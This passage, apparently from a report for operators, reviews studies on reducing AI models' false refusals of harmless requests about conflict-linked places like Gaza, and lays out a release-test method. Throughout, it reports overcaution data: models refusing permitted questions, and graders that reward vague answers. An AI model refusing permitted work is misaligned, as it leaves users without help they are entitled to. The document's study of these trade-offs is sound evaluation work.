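Language models need the same kind of examples, paired with answers. In their work on refusal triggers, Xue and colleagues made examples like this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request in the refusal training data and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. In the same way, a request about smuggling weapons into Gaza could become one about sending medical supplies there. The training data would then contain "Gaza" with both a refusal and an answer, so the model would have to rely on the other words to distinguish the two requests.

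Xue and colleagues gave refusal training to a version of Llama 3 8B that had been altered to stop it refusing. When they used about 22,000 general requests as the harmless half of the training data, the model learned to refuse almost everything, including 96 per cent of primary-school maths problems. When they instead used just 248 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, it refused 1 per cent of the maths problems, and its refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent.

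The look-alikes also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. On one test set, the share it didn't refuse rose from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent, compared with 86 per cent before any refusal training. In the paper's results for this model, false refusals were more common than before refusal training on all five harmless test sets, although the paper says they were less common. On OR-Bench, the rate was 59 per cent, compared with 17 per cent before refusal training.

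*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produced look-alikes on a much larger scale. One language model wrote requests meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, and another judged whether they were harmless. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model in a separate group refused it and a final check found it harmless. This gave them about 15,000 training examples in 44 safety categories, plus a test set of 1,100 that people had checked. Each training answer names the safe and unsafe readings of the request, responds to the safe one and adds a caution about the unsafe one.

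They then trained five small models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. With the FalseReject examples, Llama 3 8B's outright refusals fell from 55 to 35 per cent on the hard OR-Bench prompts and from 43 to 1 per cent on the researchers' own test set. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on Sorry-Bench, one of four safety tests, also fell, from 5.3 to 4.4 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, OR-Bench refusals fell from 47 to 23 per cent and unsafe answers on Sorry-Bench from 8.2 to 5.3 per cent.

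The much larger gain on their own test set suggests that the models partly learned to recognise that style of request. The researchers also trained base models, which had not yet learned to be chatbots, so an operator who adds the same data to a finished chatbot may get a different result. (The OR-Bench figures for the two smallest models are identical to two decimal places, both before and after, which looks like a copying error.)

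Zhang, Xu and colleagues count a partial answer to a harmless request as a success, which makes sense for ambiguous questions about chemicals. But a question about hotels in Beirut has no dangerous reading, and a model that applies the cautious format too broadly might still add a warning. An operator who adapts the method to conflict-linked terms should write complete answers without warnings for clearly harmless questions, and keep the cautious format for ambiguous ones.

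### Changing behaviour after training

Some methods leave the model as it is and change how the operator's system handles each request. Yuan, Nie and colleagues tested three of them on four Llama models, using SHAP to find the word that seemed to cause the refusal. The system then told the model to disregard the word, had a language model reword the request, or reduced the attention that the model paid to the word. These are the averages for the four models:

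| Method | Safe prompts without a compliant reply | Unsafe prompts with a compliant reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 50.3% |
| Instruction to disregard the word | 7.0% | 52.6% |
| Rewording | 2.3% | 53.3% |
| Less attention to the word | 4.3% | 61.0% |

All three methods reduced false refusals but made the models comply with more unsafe prompts. The models already complied with half of the unsafe prompts before the methods were applied, and reducing attention raised that by 11 percentage points, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the methods maintain robust safety protections. Rewording had the best tradeoff, cutting false refusals by about three quarters while raising unsafe compliance by 3 percentage points.

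Having a model disregard a dangerous-sounding word, or rewording the question to avoid it, suits cases where the word isn't the subject, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process, but conflict-linked terms often are the subject. A model can't explain the history of the Taliban well while disregarding the word "Taliban", and rewording a question about Aleppo may turn it into one about Syria in general. The operator has to check both that the model answered and that the answer is still right.

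*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts how a model chooses its next word, without changing the wording of the request. The paper found that when a model refuses a harmless request, words that could begin an answer are still among the candidates for its next word. The method compares the model's word probabilities with and without an extremely strict safety instruction, and uses the difference, which shows how strongly the model tends towards a refusal, to adjust the choice. Across five test sets, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35 per cent on average and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13 per cent. It needs access to the model's word probabilities, so an operator that rents a model from another company may not be able to use it.

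### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

A model that has learned only to answer or refuse has no good response to a request that is partly harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much of an answer as its rules allow. In the main training stage, automated graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product:

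reward = helpfulness × safety

An unsafe reply scores zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores low. A refusal with an explanation and a useful alternative scores higher, and a full answer to a harmless question scores highest.

The researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new model's replies as safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. However, the automated grading showed a small rise in unsafe replies to malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these were mostly less serious failures.

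They report helpfulness scores, not a false refusal rate, so it isn't clear how many harmless requests the older method refused. The gain in helpfulness was small on clearly harmless requests. The method also doesn't guarantee that later models will rarely refuse harmless requests. GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, although outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI trained it.

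For places and names, the safety grader is the weak point. Suppose a full answer about shipping medicine to Gaza gets 1 for helpfulness but only 0.4 for safety, because the grader reacts to the word "Gaza". Its reward is 0.4. A vague reply that recommends contacting an aid agency gets 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.5, and the model learns to be vague about Gaza. The refusal rate would not reveal the problem. Before using a grader in training, the operator should test it on matched pairs of requests and answers, differing only in the place or name, and check that it scores both versions alike.

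### Do fewer refusals mean less safety?

A model can refuse few harmless requests and still be safe, so these repairs need not make it help more people do harm. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to toxic ones. Airavata refused 40.7 per cent of harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7 per cent of the toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B had rates of 0.8 and 0.16 per cent.

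The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that a particular repair will leave a model just as safe. Suppose a well-trained model refuses 3 per cent of harmless requests and answers 1 per cent of harmful ones, while a badly trained one refuses 10 per cent and answers 5 per cent. The well-trained model does better on both measures. But if the operator then makes it less strict, its false refusals might fall to 1 per cent and its harmful answers rise to 4 per cent.

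The result also depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38, meaning that models with fewer false refusals tended to give more harmful answers. With so few models, this could still be chance, but it is not good evidence that the two are unrelated. The measure of harm is also unreliable, which can hide a real correlation. The two judge models' ratings agreed much less on harmful answers than on false refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B on one test set, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11 per cent according to one judge and 1.12 per cent according to the other.

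Hu found a trade-off among models that act as moderators. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 per cent of harmless texts and missed 8 per cent of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10 per cent and missed 54 per cent.

Tests that change a single model are more relevant to an operator, and their results are mixed. All three methods tested on XSB increased compliance with unsafe prompts. Xue and colleagues varied how closely the look-alikes resembled the harmful requests. With the closest ones, the model refused 21 per cent of ordinary chat requests and failed to refuse 8.0 per cent of harmful ones. With looser versions, it refused 55 to 60 per cent of the ordinary requests and failed to refuse about 4 per cent of the harmful ones. FalseReject reduced both false refusals and compliance with harmful requests in the larger models. A repair can therefore reduce false refusals without making a model less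 safe, but an operator has to measure both errors to know whether it has.

### A release test

Before releasing a repair, the operator should run both the old and new systems on a set of harmless matched prompts and a set of harmful requests that mention the same places and names. People who speak each language should write or check both sets, and none of the prompts should come from the training data. The test should cover the complete system that users get, including all its filters, because an unrepaired classifier can still block harmless prompts after the model is fixed.

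Here is an invented result for a repair that added harmless examples about Gaza, with 400 harmless and 400 harmful prompts in each row:

| Term and language | Harmless refused, old | Harmless refused, new | Harmful answered, old | Harmful answered, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, English | 6.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Lisbon, English | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.75% |
| Gaza, Arabic | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
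| Lisbon, Arabic | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.25% |
| All | 4.1% | 1.75% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The bottom row shows a large fall in false refusals and a modest rise in harmful answers, which some operators might accept. The other rows show that nearly all of the rise comes from Arabic requests about Gaza, where harmful answers tripled. The English fix is ready, but the Arabic one needs more examples of harmful requests that mention Gaza.

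Protection can be weak in one language even before a repair, as it was for Llama and Gemma in Somali. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested safety classifiers on requests to write misinformation, all of which they should have flagged. One classifier flagged fewer than 10 per cent of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but 30 to 50 per cent or more in many other languages.

The operator should decide what counts as passing before it sees any results. It might require the refusal gap for each term to be under 2 percentage points and the rise in harmful answers to be under 1 point, both at the upper end of the 95 per cent interval. If the old and new systems treat 2 per cent of harmful prompts differently, and the measured change in the rate of harmful answers is zero, the operator needs about 770 prompts to rule out a rise of 1 point. Testing 50 terms in 10 languages separately would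 take about 385,000 prompts. It is more practical to test the most common terms thoroughly and group the rest, for example by region, while still listing each term's results. Evasive answers should be counted separately, since a repair may only turn refusals into vague replies.

A passing result applies only to the versions the operator tested. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), which found fairness and robustness problems in four commercial moderation services, warns that its results could change if OpenAI updates the version tested. Operators should therefore repeat the test whenever a supplier changes a model or classifier, and whenever somebody changes the system prompt or adds many entries to a block list.

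They should also repeat the test when a conflict begins. Within days, people start to ask about towns and commanders that no test covered, governments add groups to their lists, and staff hurriedly add block-list entries. If the templates already exist in the relevant languages, a tester can insert the new names and get a first result the same day. Testers can use the logs to choose which names to test first. A sudden rise in blocked messages that mention a particular town might come from more threats or from more families looking for news, so someone who knows the language should read a sample before anyone changes the filter.
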